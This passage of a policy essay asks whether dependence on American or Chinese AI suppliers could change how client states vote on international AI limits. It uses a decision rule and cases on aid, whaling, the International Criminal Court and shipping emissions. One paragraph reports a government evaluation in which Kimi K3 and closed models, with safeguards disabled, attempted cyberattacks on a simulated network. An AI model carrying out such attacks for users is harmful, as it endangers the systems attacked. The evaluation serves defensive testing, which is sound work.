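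Commerce's stated reason for the rule is the risk that chips will end up in China. That fits the list better than the idea that the rule punishes Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil for signing the WAICO agreement that summer. Singapore faces the same requirement even though it is a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

When a supplier withholds a favour, the client may not understand why. A company that has waited three months for a licence cannot tell whether the cause is its government's vote, a worry about smuggling or a shortage of staff in Washington. If the supplier wants the delay to affect the next vote, someone has to explain the connection, and the delay then becomes a threat again, though a private one.

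Anticipation requires nothing from the supplier, because q is only a belief held by the client's officials. They may overestimate it, especially if they don't know what the supplier rewards. Krishnan said the Americans had promised that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*. But no one has published the criteria for being a trusted partner, so a cautious ambassador could easily assume that UN votes count.

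*US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, warns that trusted-partner schemes would turn access to American AI into a privilege. Such a scheme would be a better tool for influencing votes than the June letter, which made access uncertain for everyone, whatever they did. A scheme that rewards friendly states makes access depend on behaviour, which increases q, the gap between the risks of complying and defying.

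Anticipation still requires the client to know what its supplier wants. That is easy when the supplier has publicly opposed a text and much harder when it has not taken a position. The officials who deal with AI must also talk to those who decide votes, and in many governments they work in different ministries. Anticipation is probably the most common way for dependence to affect a vote, if it affects votes at all, because the supplier doesn't have to make a threat or even a decision.

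### Secret ballots, consensus and abstentions

The General Assembly elects members of the Security Council by secret ballot but votes on resolutions openly. If it voted on an AI limit in secret, q would fall almost to zero, because the supplier could not tell which states had defied it. The client would also lose the goodwill that comes from voting its view in public, so in the worked example B would fall from $150,000 to $50,000. The client would still vote its own view, because $50,000 would exceed the expected loss, which would be close to zero.

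A secret ballot would not fully protect states from a supplier's pressure. If nobody votes for a text, the count reveals how everyone voted. A supplier could also promise to reward every client in a group if the result goes its way, without knowing how each one voted. And citizens could not check how their own government voted.

Many international bodies adopt a text only if nobody objects, instead of voting. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work this way. In such a body, a supplier can block a proposed limit it dislikes without its clients' help. If the supplier wants a text adopted, any client could block it, so B can be very large. But a lone objector is easy to identify, so q may be high too.

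In consensus talks, much of the pressure is likely to come while delegates are still drafting. A client state that wants a threshold of 10^25 operations can stop arguing when its supplier proposes 10^26. No roll call records that concession, and the final text will appear to have had everyone's support.

A client can compromise by abstaining. The General Assembly counts only yes and no votes, and on important questions a resolution needs two-thirds of them. A vote of 80 to 40 just passes. If one supporter abstains, the count is 79 to 40 and the resolution fails, one yes vote short. If that supporter votes no instead, the count is 79 to 41 and the resolution needs three more yes votes. An abstention therefore helps a supplier that opposes the resolution a third as much as a no vote would, or half as much when a simple majority is enough.

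The client gives up much less by abstaining than by voting against the limit. It can tell its supplier that it did not support the limit and its citizens that it did not oppose it. A delegate who misses the vote attracts even less attention. If dependence does affect votes, it is more likely to turn supporters into abstainers or absentees than into opponents. But states abstain for many other reasons, so a count of abstentions cannot by itself measure the pressure. Zambia, for example, abstained over the cost of attending talks.

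## How far can client states protect themselves by spreading their suppliers?

A client that could quickly switch between American and Chinese suppliers would not need to abstain or keep quiet to protect its AI. This is probably the most common objection to the idea that dependence affects how states vote. The United States and China both want customers, so a client threatened by one can turn to the other, and it may get a better offer just by hinting that it will.

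### When a second supplier helps

Under the decision rule, a client votes its own view when the benefit (B) is greater than the chance of retaliation (q) times the loss from it (L). A second supplier helps by reducing L.

In the earlier example, a ministry with a tax assistant worth $2 million a year voted with its supplier at a 10% chance of retaliation, because the expected loss of $200,000 exceeded the $150,000 benefit of voting against it. If the ministry kept a rival's model tested and ready, so that switching would cost only $300,000, the expected loss would fall to $30,000. That is less than the benefit, so the ministry would vote according to its own view.

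The backup also costs money. If testing and training cost $100,000 a year, the ministry spends that amount to gain $120,000 on this vote (the $150,000 benefit minus the $30,000 expected loss). A single vote barely justifies the expense, but the backup would also help in a cut-off unrelated to voting, like the one in June 2026.

A cheap replacement is much less useful if it takes a long time to bring into service. If the rival's model took nine months, the ministry would lose $1.5 million of service while it waited, and L would be $1.8 million, almost as much as with no backup. The problem is worst for advanced chips, because Huawei makes so few that a large client cut off from Nvidia could wait years for enough of them.

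Buying different things from each supplier does not provide a backup, and it can leave a client worse off. Suppose a government buys its tax assistant from an American company and its hospital system from a Chinese one, with no replacement ready for either. Losing either system would cost it $2 million, and each supplier state has a 5% chance of retaliating against a vote it dislikes. The government expects a yes vote to bring it $150,000 in benefits. If Washington wants a no and Beijing wants a yes, either vote carries an expected loss of $100,000, so the threats cancel out and the government votes as it likes. If both want a no, a yes vote carries an expected loss of $200,000, which exceeds the benefit, so the government votes no. With only the American supplier, the expected loss would be $100,000 and the government would vote yes.

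The rivalry between the United States and China protects a client state much better on questions that divide them than on a strict limit on AI training. Both could easily want the client to vote the same way on such a limit, because nearly all the companies it would bind are American or Chinese.

### Who belongs to which camp

A government can also hedge politically by joining both the American and the Chinese initiatives. SESEC lists 37 signatories of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, and ITIF counts 25 for the American-led Pax Silica declaration, including the European Union. Only Kazakhstan appears in both groups.

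Kazakhstan also signed the Joint Statement, the American-led text with 35 signatories, so at least one country is on both that list and WAICO's. Any others on both lists would have to be signatories outside Pax Silica. China's count of WAICO members had risen to 38 by November, so WAICO's overlap with Pax Silica may also have grown by one.

| Membership | Most populous developing states, apart from China |
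|---|---|
| WAICO only | Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Vietnam |
| Pax Silica only | India, Philippines |
| Both | Kazakhstan |
| Neither | Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt, Democratic Republic of the Congo |

The five states in the bottom row together have about 770 million people. About 130 of the UN's 193 members had joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica by August, although some had signed the Joint Statement. Most governments have therefore not formally chosen a side.

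These lists don't reliably show where governments buy their AI, and far more governments probably spread their purchases across suppliers than the single overlap suggests.

### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative in June (Kemelova, *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy*, 2026). At that month's summit, the United States announced plans for a joint economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). Three weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

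RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* says the country did so because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

In August 2026, Reuters reported in *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* that Washington was preparing to warn dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes the draft letter, which the State Department had addressed to the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement. Without naming China, officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing."

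The draft was undated, and it is unclear whether the department ever sent it. In September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* still described Kazakhstan as a member of both camps, as did RUSI in late October.

The draft is the closest thing to public evidence for the third premise, that suppliers use their leverage to influence clients' positions on AI risk. American officials were prepared to make the benefits of an AI partnership depend on which AI governance body a client joined. But the reported text concerns membership in these bodies, not votes on AI limits. The penalty is exclusion from Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition, and a client outside it could still buy Nvidia chips.

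A government normally hedges between suppliers to limit what any one of them can take away. If a supplier punishes the hedging itself, the client is at risk before any vote takes place. Kazakhstan can take this risk more safely than most clients because it has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, and expelling it might push those minerals towards China. Washington would lose much less by expelling El Salvador.

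### Kenya's ties to both sides

Kenya deals with both supplier states but has formally joined only the Chinese-led body, WAICO. Kenya was one of its 29 founding signatories but had not ratified the agreement by 6 November, when China became the first state to do so. Kenya also has an older tie to China through Huawei, which built the national data centre at Konza, south-east of Nairobi, under a 2019 agreement worth about $173 million.

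The American projects in Kenya are mostly still plans. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre that was to start with 100 megawatts of geothermal power at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley. The companies hoped to expand it to a gigawatt, more than a third of Kenya's peak electricity demand. The project's timetable is uncertain.

Kenya may also be able to secure a technology agreement with the United States. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, Munga (2026) argues for one like those the United States has made with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. In June 2026 the deal was still a proposal, and Munga wrote that no structured AI partnership between the United States and Africa had yet emerged. Munga warns that if Washington delays, rival technology may become entrenched in countries such as Kenya. If American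 officials share this concern, Kenya's ties with China should make them more eager to make an offer.

Those ties could also become an obstacle. All four countries with such agreements are in Pax Silica and none is in WAICO. If American officials applied the draft letter's reasoning to Kenya, they might ask it to leave WAICO first. Kenya would then have to choose between a funded partnership and membership of an organisation that has barely started work. That choice would test the argument better than most UN votes, because the offer, the condition and the response might all be visible.

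Kenya also has partners other than the United States and China. It is working with Italy and India to spread AI services, and the United Arab Emirates has announced a $1 billion initiative to expand AI in Africa. These partners widen Kenya's choice of funding and applications more than its choice of chips, because India and the Emirates also buy most of their chips from American companies.

### Running open-weight models at home

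A government can protect itself from both supplier states at once by running a downloaded model on its own machines. The price depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. A server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips has about 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, so the model would barely fit, and a ministry would probably need a second server to leave room for users' requests. Two servers would cost roughly $1 million, before electricity, cooling and staff. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only about 15 gigabytes and can run on a single graphics card that costs a few thousand dollars. A model of that size may well be enough to answer taxpayers' routine questions.

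The gap between open-weight and closed models still matters for harder work. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the same skill that defenders use to find weaknesses in their own systems. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the testers did.

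Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary office tasks. A six-month gap could badly hurt a bank whose attackers have the best closed model, but few tax offices would notice it.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the American export programme already refuses packages that contain one. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 to protect itself from Washington still relies on a Chinese company for new versions and, in most cases, on an American company for chips.

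The ministry also takes over work that a cloud company would otherwise do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and Moonshot warns that the model may act unexpectedly when instructions are ambiguous. The ministry therefore needs staff who can restrict what the model can access and check what it does.

### Sharing computers and negotiating guarantees

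Small states can reduce the cost by sharing servers. Suppose ten ministries in different countries each need two servers at their busiest hour. They would buy 20 in total if each bought its own. If their busy hours rarely coincide, eight shared servers might be enough, which would save $6 million at $500,000 a server.

A shared facility also makes it harder for a supplier to retaliate against one member alone. If the supplier stopped supporting the facility because of one country's vote, it would also hurt the other nine members, including any that had voted as the supplier wanted. The supplier could ask the host country to exclude the country it wanted to punish, but the host would have to agree. Pooling therefore lowers q in the decision rule, as well as the cost of a backup.

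Members of the pool would need reliable cables between them, laws that let officials store records abroad, and confidence that the host would not cut them off. They would also need a common policy on suppliers, and South-East Asia shows how difficult that can be. Seven members of ASEAN, the regional bloc, have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that ASEAN has no position on either. If the bloc built a shared centre in Malaysia with American chips, it would probably need licences under the November export rule, and American officials could object to some of the centre's users.

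Client states could also seek a guarantee of access. When Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, customers abroad had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Better contracts would help only a little, because a company can't promise to disobey its own government. It could promise a refund, but that would not restore a hospital's or ministry's service.

Advance notice of a cutoff would protect the client more, if the supplier state agreed to give it. With six months' notice, the ministry in the nine-month switch example would be without service for three months instead of nine, and its loss would fall from $1.8 million to $800,000. The supplier would probably want something in return, such as a higher price or a longer contract, and a longer contract would add to lock-in.

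Governments can give broader guarantees than companies, but they can also attach broader conditions. The United States, for example, limited the assurance it gave India to "trusted partners".

### Can poorer states gain from the rivalry?

Tran expects "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and useful ties to both powers, to gain influence as intermediaries as well as protect themselves. Tran's three cases follow different strategies.

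South Korea's strategy has been to delay. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but its chipmakers depend on American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of that equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. The waivers gave the companies time to change their plans, but American officials could end them at their discretion. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would do so, and it later allowed shipments for 2026 under annual licences, which left South Korea with less secure access.

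Singapore aligns with different partners on different issues. Much of South-East Asia's data passes through its cables and data centres, and it has published AI governance guidelines since 2019. Tran thinks foreign companies and regulators rely on Singapore's audits and certificates because they cannot inspect the AI systems themselves. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion away from precaution and security and towards development and inclusion. Tran finds similar language in later AI negotiations.

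India's case is the most relevant to AI limits. India used its influence to give development more weight relative to precaution, so if client states became more independent, the result could be looser thresholds as easily as tighter ones.

South Korea, Singapore and India have since moved closer to Washington on supply chains. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists all three among the ten signatories of an American-led declaration in November 2026 against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. This is compatible with Tran's theory, since a country can side with the United States on smuggling and with nobody on AI risk. But it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any behaviour fits if signing counts as selective alignment and refusing to sign counts as hedging. Tran does not claim that the three governments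 planned their strategies and describes the study as an initial exploration.

Singapore, which in September was considering an invitation to join WAICO, may provide a clearer test. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes analysts who warned that joining could bring American technology sanctions. One of them, Miguel Alberto Gomez, also thought membership would reduce Singapore's reliance on the United States and give it access to technology it could not develop alone. If such a rich and well-connected country stayed out because it feared sanctions, poorer ones would have little reason to feel safe joining.

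Most developing states cannot copy South Korea or Singapore. South Korea makes most of the world's memory chips, so American officials risk disrupting their own industry if they push it too far. Lesotho has nothing comparable, and it would need engineers and auditors before anyone relied on its safety certificates. A few poorer states do have something hard to replace. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for instance, mines most of the world's cobalt, which could give it the kind of influence Kazakhstan has, even without an AI industry.

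India's approach is easier to copy because it requires diplomats rather than chip factories. The Group of 77 can get a phrase into a UN text if its members stay united, but a small state acting alone has less chance of being heard.

Poorer states can also delay, as Bangladesh seems to be doing. An American envoy invited it to join Pax Silica in August 2026, but it has joined neither camp. Munga notes that analysts also call Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa swing states, meaning that they have not settled on American or Chinese technology rather than that they broker between the two powers. Being undecided gives a government bargaining power, though it may prefer to use that power to get a cheaper loan rather than the freedom to vote as it chooses. It loses much of that power once it is locked in to one supplier.

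## Has economic dependence changed votes on other international limits?

Since the 1960s, researchers have tested whether poorer states vote with the countries they depend on. According to *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2020), a 1964 study linked American aid to votes on some questions, including whether to admit Communist China to the UN.

The evidence is hard to interpret for the same reason as Argentina's nuclear vote. Donors give more aid to friendly states, which tend to vote with them anyway, so a link between aid and votes doesn't prove that the aid changed any votes. The best studies therefore look for a change in aid, or in the value of a vote, that friendly relations can't explain.

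### Aid to members of the Security Council

Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. A state's vote therefore becomes much more valuable when the state joins the Council and loses most of that value when it leaves, even if its relations with Washington stay the same.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used the rotation of the council's temporary seats to study aid to developing countries, with American figures from 1946 to 2001. It found that a country's American aid rose by 59% when it joined the council, and its UN aid by 8%. The average member could expect about $16 million more a year from the United States, and about $45 million more in years with a major diplomatic crisis.

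The timing of the extra aid makes it unlikely that Council members receive it because the seat makes their needs more visible or because they are becoming more prominent in general. Aid rose sharply in the year a country was elected and fell back almost as soon as its term ended, although its needs and prominence would hardly have vanished so quickly. The larger increases in crisis years also suggest that the value of the vote explains the extra aid, because countries can't choose to serve when a crisis happens.

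Kuziemko and Werker measured what countries received but not how they voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) added Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. American allies that voted with the United States received more bilateral aid, while less friendly states that did so received more loans from the International Monetary Fund. This links the money to the votes, but some of these states might have voted the same way without it.

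The United States also cut aid to Yemen for voting against the 1990 resolution that authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The resolution passed by 12 votes to 2, so Yemen's vote did not affect the result. A supplier can therefore retaliate over a vote it has won, perhaps to warn other states.

Trade seems to follow the same pattern. *The Geoeconomics of Imports* (2026) finds that American imports from newly elected council members rise, mostly from swing countries, and that members with larger increases vote more closely with the United States. Imports from these countries also face lower duties. But much of the increase comes from companies that lobby mainly on issues overseen by senators on the Foreign Relations Committee, so some of it may reflect those companies' influence more than an American plan to win votes.

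Votes on an AI resolution in the General Assembly would probably attract much smaller rewards than votes in the Security Council. The Council can authorise wars and impose sanctions, and its resolutions need nine votes. The Assembly has 193 members and can mostly only make recommendations.

### American aid and General Assembly votes

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. Earlier research had produced mixed results, which they suspected was because it had lumped all aid together. A government can spend budget support largely as it likes, but it has to spend aid for a school project on the school. They expected recipient governments to give more in return for the kinds of aid those governments valued most.

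They found that mainly general budget support and untied grants, which recipients don't have to spend on American goods, drew votes towards the United States. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. These comparisons help to separate influence from friendship, because friendship might be expected to affect votes for other donors too. But friendship could still explain the votes if Washington reserves its most convenient aid for its closest friends.

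Dreher and colleagues counted two states as agreeing only if they did exactly the same thing. If the United States votes no and a client state moves from yes to an abstention, the client has made a concession, but it is counted as disagreeing both times. The measure therefore doesn't capture the concession that a client under pressure is most likely to make. Other researchers give an abstention half a point, which would capture it. Under both methods, agreement can also rise because the Assembly votes on different questions, even if no government has changed its position.

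Changes in aid may matter more than its level. Dreher and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Wang of 65 countries' votes on questions that the State Department had classed as important. Agreement with the United States rose when American aid rose, but the amount of aid had no significant effect. A state that has received the same aid for years may take it for granted.

A 1998 study by Lundborg examined the Cold War, when two rival powers competed for support as the United States and China do now. From 1948 to 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union both used aid to attract political support, and recipients used their support to attract aid. Both donors gained influence despite their rivalry, but the rivalry gave recipients bargaining power.

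The American AI export packages look more like the aid that bought few votes, because they come as projects built mostly on American hardware. Dreher and colleagues cite an estimate that tying aid to the donor's goods reduces its value to the recipient by 13–23%, so a finance minister would usually prefer cash.

### Trade with China and Chinese loans

*The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade* (Kreps and Flores-Macías, 2013) examined African and Latin American states from 1992 to 2006, when China became a major trading partner for many of them. The more a state traded with China, the more closely it voted with China on UN resolutions about human rights in particular countries. Because China might trade more with states that already agree with it, the study used a statistical model that allows for influence in both directions. The result still depends on the model correctly separating the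 effect of trade on votes from the effect of agreement on trade.

Their finding contradicts some earlier work. The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters, contrasts it with the political scientist Robert Ross's 2006 conclusion that economic ties alone did not lead East Asian states to align with China.

Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2021) found a better way to rule out friendship between governments as the explanation. They used changes in trade caused by things outside the relationship, such as China's rapid growth and the falling cost of air travel. Cheaper flights increased trade most between countries that had been far apart by sea, whether or not their governments were friendly. As a country became more dependent on a trading partner, it moved politically towards that partner in its UN votes and alliances.

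This is the strongest statistical support for the general idea that dependence affects foreign policy. But it concerns gradual changes across many issues and can't show why they happened. Exporters may have lobbied their governments, as Hirschman expected, or officials who dealt with each other every week may have come to agree. Either could happen without the partner using any leverage.

The results for Africa are less consistent. Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019), in *Power Plays and Balancing Acts*, compared African states' UN votes and speeches with their trade with China. More trade with China moved these states closer to American positions, except on human rights. A government that relies more on China may hedge by staying on good terms with Washington too. The human rights exception may explain some of the difference from Kreps and Flores-Macías, who looked at human rights votes.

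Chinese loans may even reduce support for China. *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment* reports that African states moved away from China politically as they borrowed more from it, while trade and investment moved them closer. It suggests that debt problems strained relations. The negative effect is tentative because the study tries to isolate the effect of lending by using the ratio of a country's Chinese debt to its GDP, which results from earlier lending decisions that may have been political.

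Aid can also depend on how a state votes. Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, in *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), estimated that an African state that voted with China 10% more often would receive 86% more Chinese aid on average. A government that knows about this pattern has a reason to change its vote, but the same pattern would appear if China were only rewarding governments that already agreed with it.

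None of these studies separates digital infrastructure from other trade and lending, so they can't show whether a Huawei network or a rented AI model affects votes in the same way as a road or a copper contract.

### Japanese aid and the whaling ban

Statistics on thousands of votes can hide what happens when a powerful state cares a lot about one limit. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. Lifting the ban requires three-quarters of the votes cast. Japan wanted to resume whaling. Over the following decades, many small Caribbean, Pacific and African states joined the commission and voted with Japan, and many received Japanese fisheries aid. Landlocked Mali and Mongolia also joined.

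Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official in Japan's Fisheries Agency, told Australian television in 2001 that diplomacy and development aid were Japan's main tools for winning support. The Japanese government denied buying votes. Strand and Tuman (2012) later found a statistical link between Japanese aid and voting with Japan in the International Whaling Commission.

In June 2006, at a meeting in Saint Kitts and Nevis, Japan's side won a 33 to 32 vote on a declaration that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The ban stayed in place because lifting it required 49 of the 65 votes.

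Most of the new members had no earlier position on whaling for Japan to change. Japan gained support by helping to bring in states that had little at stake. Under the earlier decision rule, Mali's benefit from voting its own view on whales (B) was close to zero, so even a small amount of aid could outweigh it. The whaling case suggests that wider participation may not produce stricter AI limits, because a rich member can win the votes of governments that care little about the issue with little aid.

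By the 2000s Brazil, Argentina and South Africa opposed Japan on whaling, although Brazil had voted with Japan against the ban in 1982. All three depended less on Japanese aid and had whale-watching businesses and voters who cared about whales. Dominica, a much smaller Caribbean state, took longer to change sides. Its environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in 2000 over the government's vote with Japan and accused Japan of extortion. In 2008 the prime minister, Roosevelt Skerrit, ended Dominica's support for whaling, which fit poorly with the island's image as a nature tourism destination.

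Public voting at the International Whaling Commission also helped Japan's opponents. Caribbean governments worried that environmental groups would organise tourism boycotts against them, and Japan repeatedly proposed secret ballots, which the commission narrowly rejected in 2005 and 2006. When votes are public, the strongest pressure on a small state may come from someone other than its donor.

Japan never won the three-quarters majority it needed to resume commercial whaling. Its final attempt failed by 41 votes to 27 in 2018, and it left the International Whaling Commission the next year. Some of its former allies have kept voting the same way. In 2024, a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic received 40 votes to 14, one short of the majority it needed. These states may still want Japanese aid, or they may have believed in their position all along.

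### American pressure over the International Criminal Court

In 2002 the International Criminal Court gained the power to try people for war crimes committed on its members' territory, including citizens of states that had not joined. The United States, which had not joined, asked governments around the world to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the court. A member of the court that signed could be breaking an obligation it had just accepted.

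The United States made an unusually precise threat to members of the International Criminal Court. A law of August 2002 banned military aid, from 1 July 2003, to members that had not signed agreements not to surrender Americans to the court. The law exempted NATO members and some other allies, and the president could waive the ban. When the deadline passed, the United States suspended about $48 million in aid to 35 states. Congress extended the penalty to some economic aid in December 2004.

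More than 100 governments eventually signed, but fewer than half of the court's members did. Colombia, which relied on American military help against its guerrillas, signed in September 2003, after the suspension. Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Mali and Costa Rica refused.

Judith Kelley examined these choices in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007). Governments had revealed their views on the court while negotiating it in the 1990s, so Kelley could account for what they had wanted before the United States applied any pressure. Studies of UN votes rarely have such a record. Governments that had favoured a strong court were more likely to refuse, but their earlier views didn't fully explain the refusals. Members with a strong commitment to the rule of law also refused because they thought they should keep a promise they had made.

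Many of these states had little money at stake. An average share of the $48 million would have been about $1.4 million, and Costa Rica has no army. The loss (L) was too small to outweigh the value these governments placed on the court, even though the chance of retaliation (q) was close to 100%.

The penalties also hurt the United States. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in Latin America, told Congress in 2005 that they were reducing American contact with the region's armed forces while China was increasing its own. In 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the policy to the United States shooting itself in the foot, and President George W. Bush waived the ban on training for many countries. Congress repealed the remaining limits on military aid in 2008, and the states that had refused to sign got most of their access back without signing.

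### Threats over shipping emissions

The shipping case resembles a possible AI vote more closely, because the United States tried to stop a binding global limit that would have restricted its own companies. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, spent years negotiating its Net-Zero Framework, which would require ships to use progressively cleaner fuel or pay for falling short. Mongabay's *Nations delay vote on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025) cites an estimate that by 2035 a mid-sized ship burning conventional fuel could pay an extra $1.5 million a year. The payments would raise roughly $11–13 billion a year, some of which would go to developing countries.

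In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. They planned to adopt it in October and had good reason to expect it to pass, since adoption needed a two-thirds majority and the draft had won 80% of the votes for or against in April.

In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) stated the administration's opposition in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* and warned that it would retaliate against supporters. In a second statement, on 10 October, the administration threatened specific penalties, including visa restrictions, sanctions on officials and barring ships registered in supporting countries from American ports, according to TerraDaily.

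American officials also made threats in private, according to nine diplomats who spoke anonymously to the *New York Times*. Friedman, Bearak and Smialek report in *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure* that officials aimed most of these threats at small or poor countries that depended on the United States. They told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could not go ashore in American ports, and they told Caribbean diplomats that the United States might bar them from entering. The administration denied threatening or intimidating diplomats but acknowledged derailing the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

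On 17 October, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. If four of the 57 had voted against it, the motion would have failed in a 53–53 tie.

A postponement was also easier to support than a rejection. It needed only a simple majority, and Mongabay notes that 27 delegations could vote on it that could not have voted on adoption. Opponents could have blocked adoption with just over a third of the votes, but many states would then have had to reject a text they had approved six months earlier. By voting for a delay, they could give the United States what it wanted and still say they supported the framework.

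### Who changed sides, and who did not

China, India and Panama supported the framework in April but voted for the delay in October, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). A Climate Home News report republished by Little Bunker (2025) adds Colombia, Kenya, Liberia, the Bahamas, and Saint Kitts and Nevis to this group. Japan, Greece and Cyprus had also supported the framework but abstained on the delay.

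The threat to ban ships was especially serious for Panama, Liberia and the Bahamas, which earn money by registering foreign owners' ships. Owners whose ships were barred from American ports could move them to another country's register, so these states risked losing the whole business. The framework's benefit, by comparison, was distant and shared with everyone.

American pressure can't explain every switch. China is hardly a dependent state, and a State Department official told Friedman and colleagues that the American and Saudi effort had helped countries with their own reservations vote against the deal. Researchers at University College London considered American and Saudi pressure central but found it hard to separate the causes of the overall change, according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO’s Net Zero Framework discussions*. Many of the governments that had opposed adoption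 resumed negotiating the details the following week.

Later events suggest that some governments had not changed their minds about the framework. Sea and Job lists Colombia and Kenya among the 55 countries that spoke in favour of it at the next round of talks, in spring 2026. A public record could hardly contain a clearer sign of pressure than a government supporting a limit, voting to delay it after an American threat and then supporting it again. This is not proof, because a government could sincerely have wanted more time to find a compromise.

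Brazil, most EU states and several Pacific islands voted against the delay. The EU has a large market and could retaliate, and it already charges ships for some of their emissions. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* reports that American officials had threatened some European negotiators personally, but the EU's diplomats held firm. Pacific islands such as Vanuatu have no such power, but rising seas threaten their existence, so they had much to gain from voting their own view. Some had abstained in April because they found the framework too weak, but moved towards supporting it in October.

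### What has happened to the framework since

The United States kept pressing other countries to oppose the charge. *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* (Schonhardt 2026) describes a draft diplomatic cable from February 2026 that warned dozens of countries against adopting it. Liberia and Panama, which had voted for the delay, joined Argentina in proposing a revised version, according to Dialogue Earth's *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*. At the end of the spring talks, the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the organisation was "back on track" but had to rebuild trust (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026)).

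Governments met again in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026 but did not vote on the framework. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that most countries backed the framework's core design but that differences with a handful of others blocked progress. Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote could make the rules harder to implement (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

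Instead, governments agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would replace the framework's two tiers of fuel targets with a single one, at least at first. It would also let shipowners meet their obligations by investing in potentially profitable green projects, an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Tonga has objected to parts of the outline, and Tuvalu's foreign minister has raised the possibility of going to the International Court of Justice.

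According to Carbon Brief, China still backs the original framework, as do the EU, Brazil and small island states. A majority can therefore want a limit and still end up negotiating a weaker one. The October vote delayed the framework by a year, which gave opponents time to reopen the text, and supporters have since made concessions to keep the organisation together.

### When pressure worked

The cases support the basic logic of the decision rule. Pressure worked best on governments that stood to lose a lot and cared little about the issue, such as Liberia with its shipping register. It worked badly on Costa Rica over the court and on Vanuatu over climate, and poverty alone did not make a state give in.

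| Case | What states could lose | What the powerful state asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Fisheries aid | Votes with Japan, meeting after meeting | A majority of one in 2006, but never the three-quarters needed |
| Criminal court | Military aid, later some economic aid | A signature by July 2003 | Over 100 signed, but most of the court's members refused |
| Shipping | Access to American ports, visas, trade | A vote to postpone | Postponement by 57 to 49, then a weaker text |

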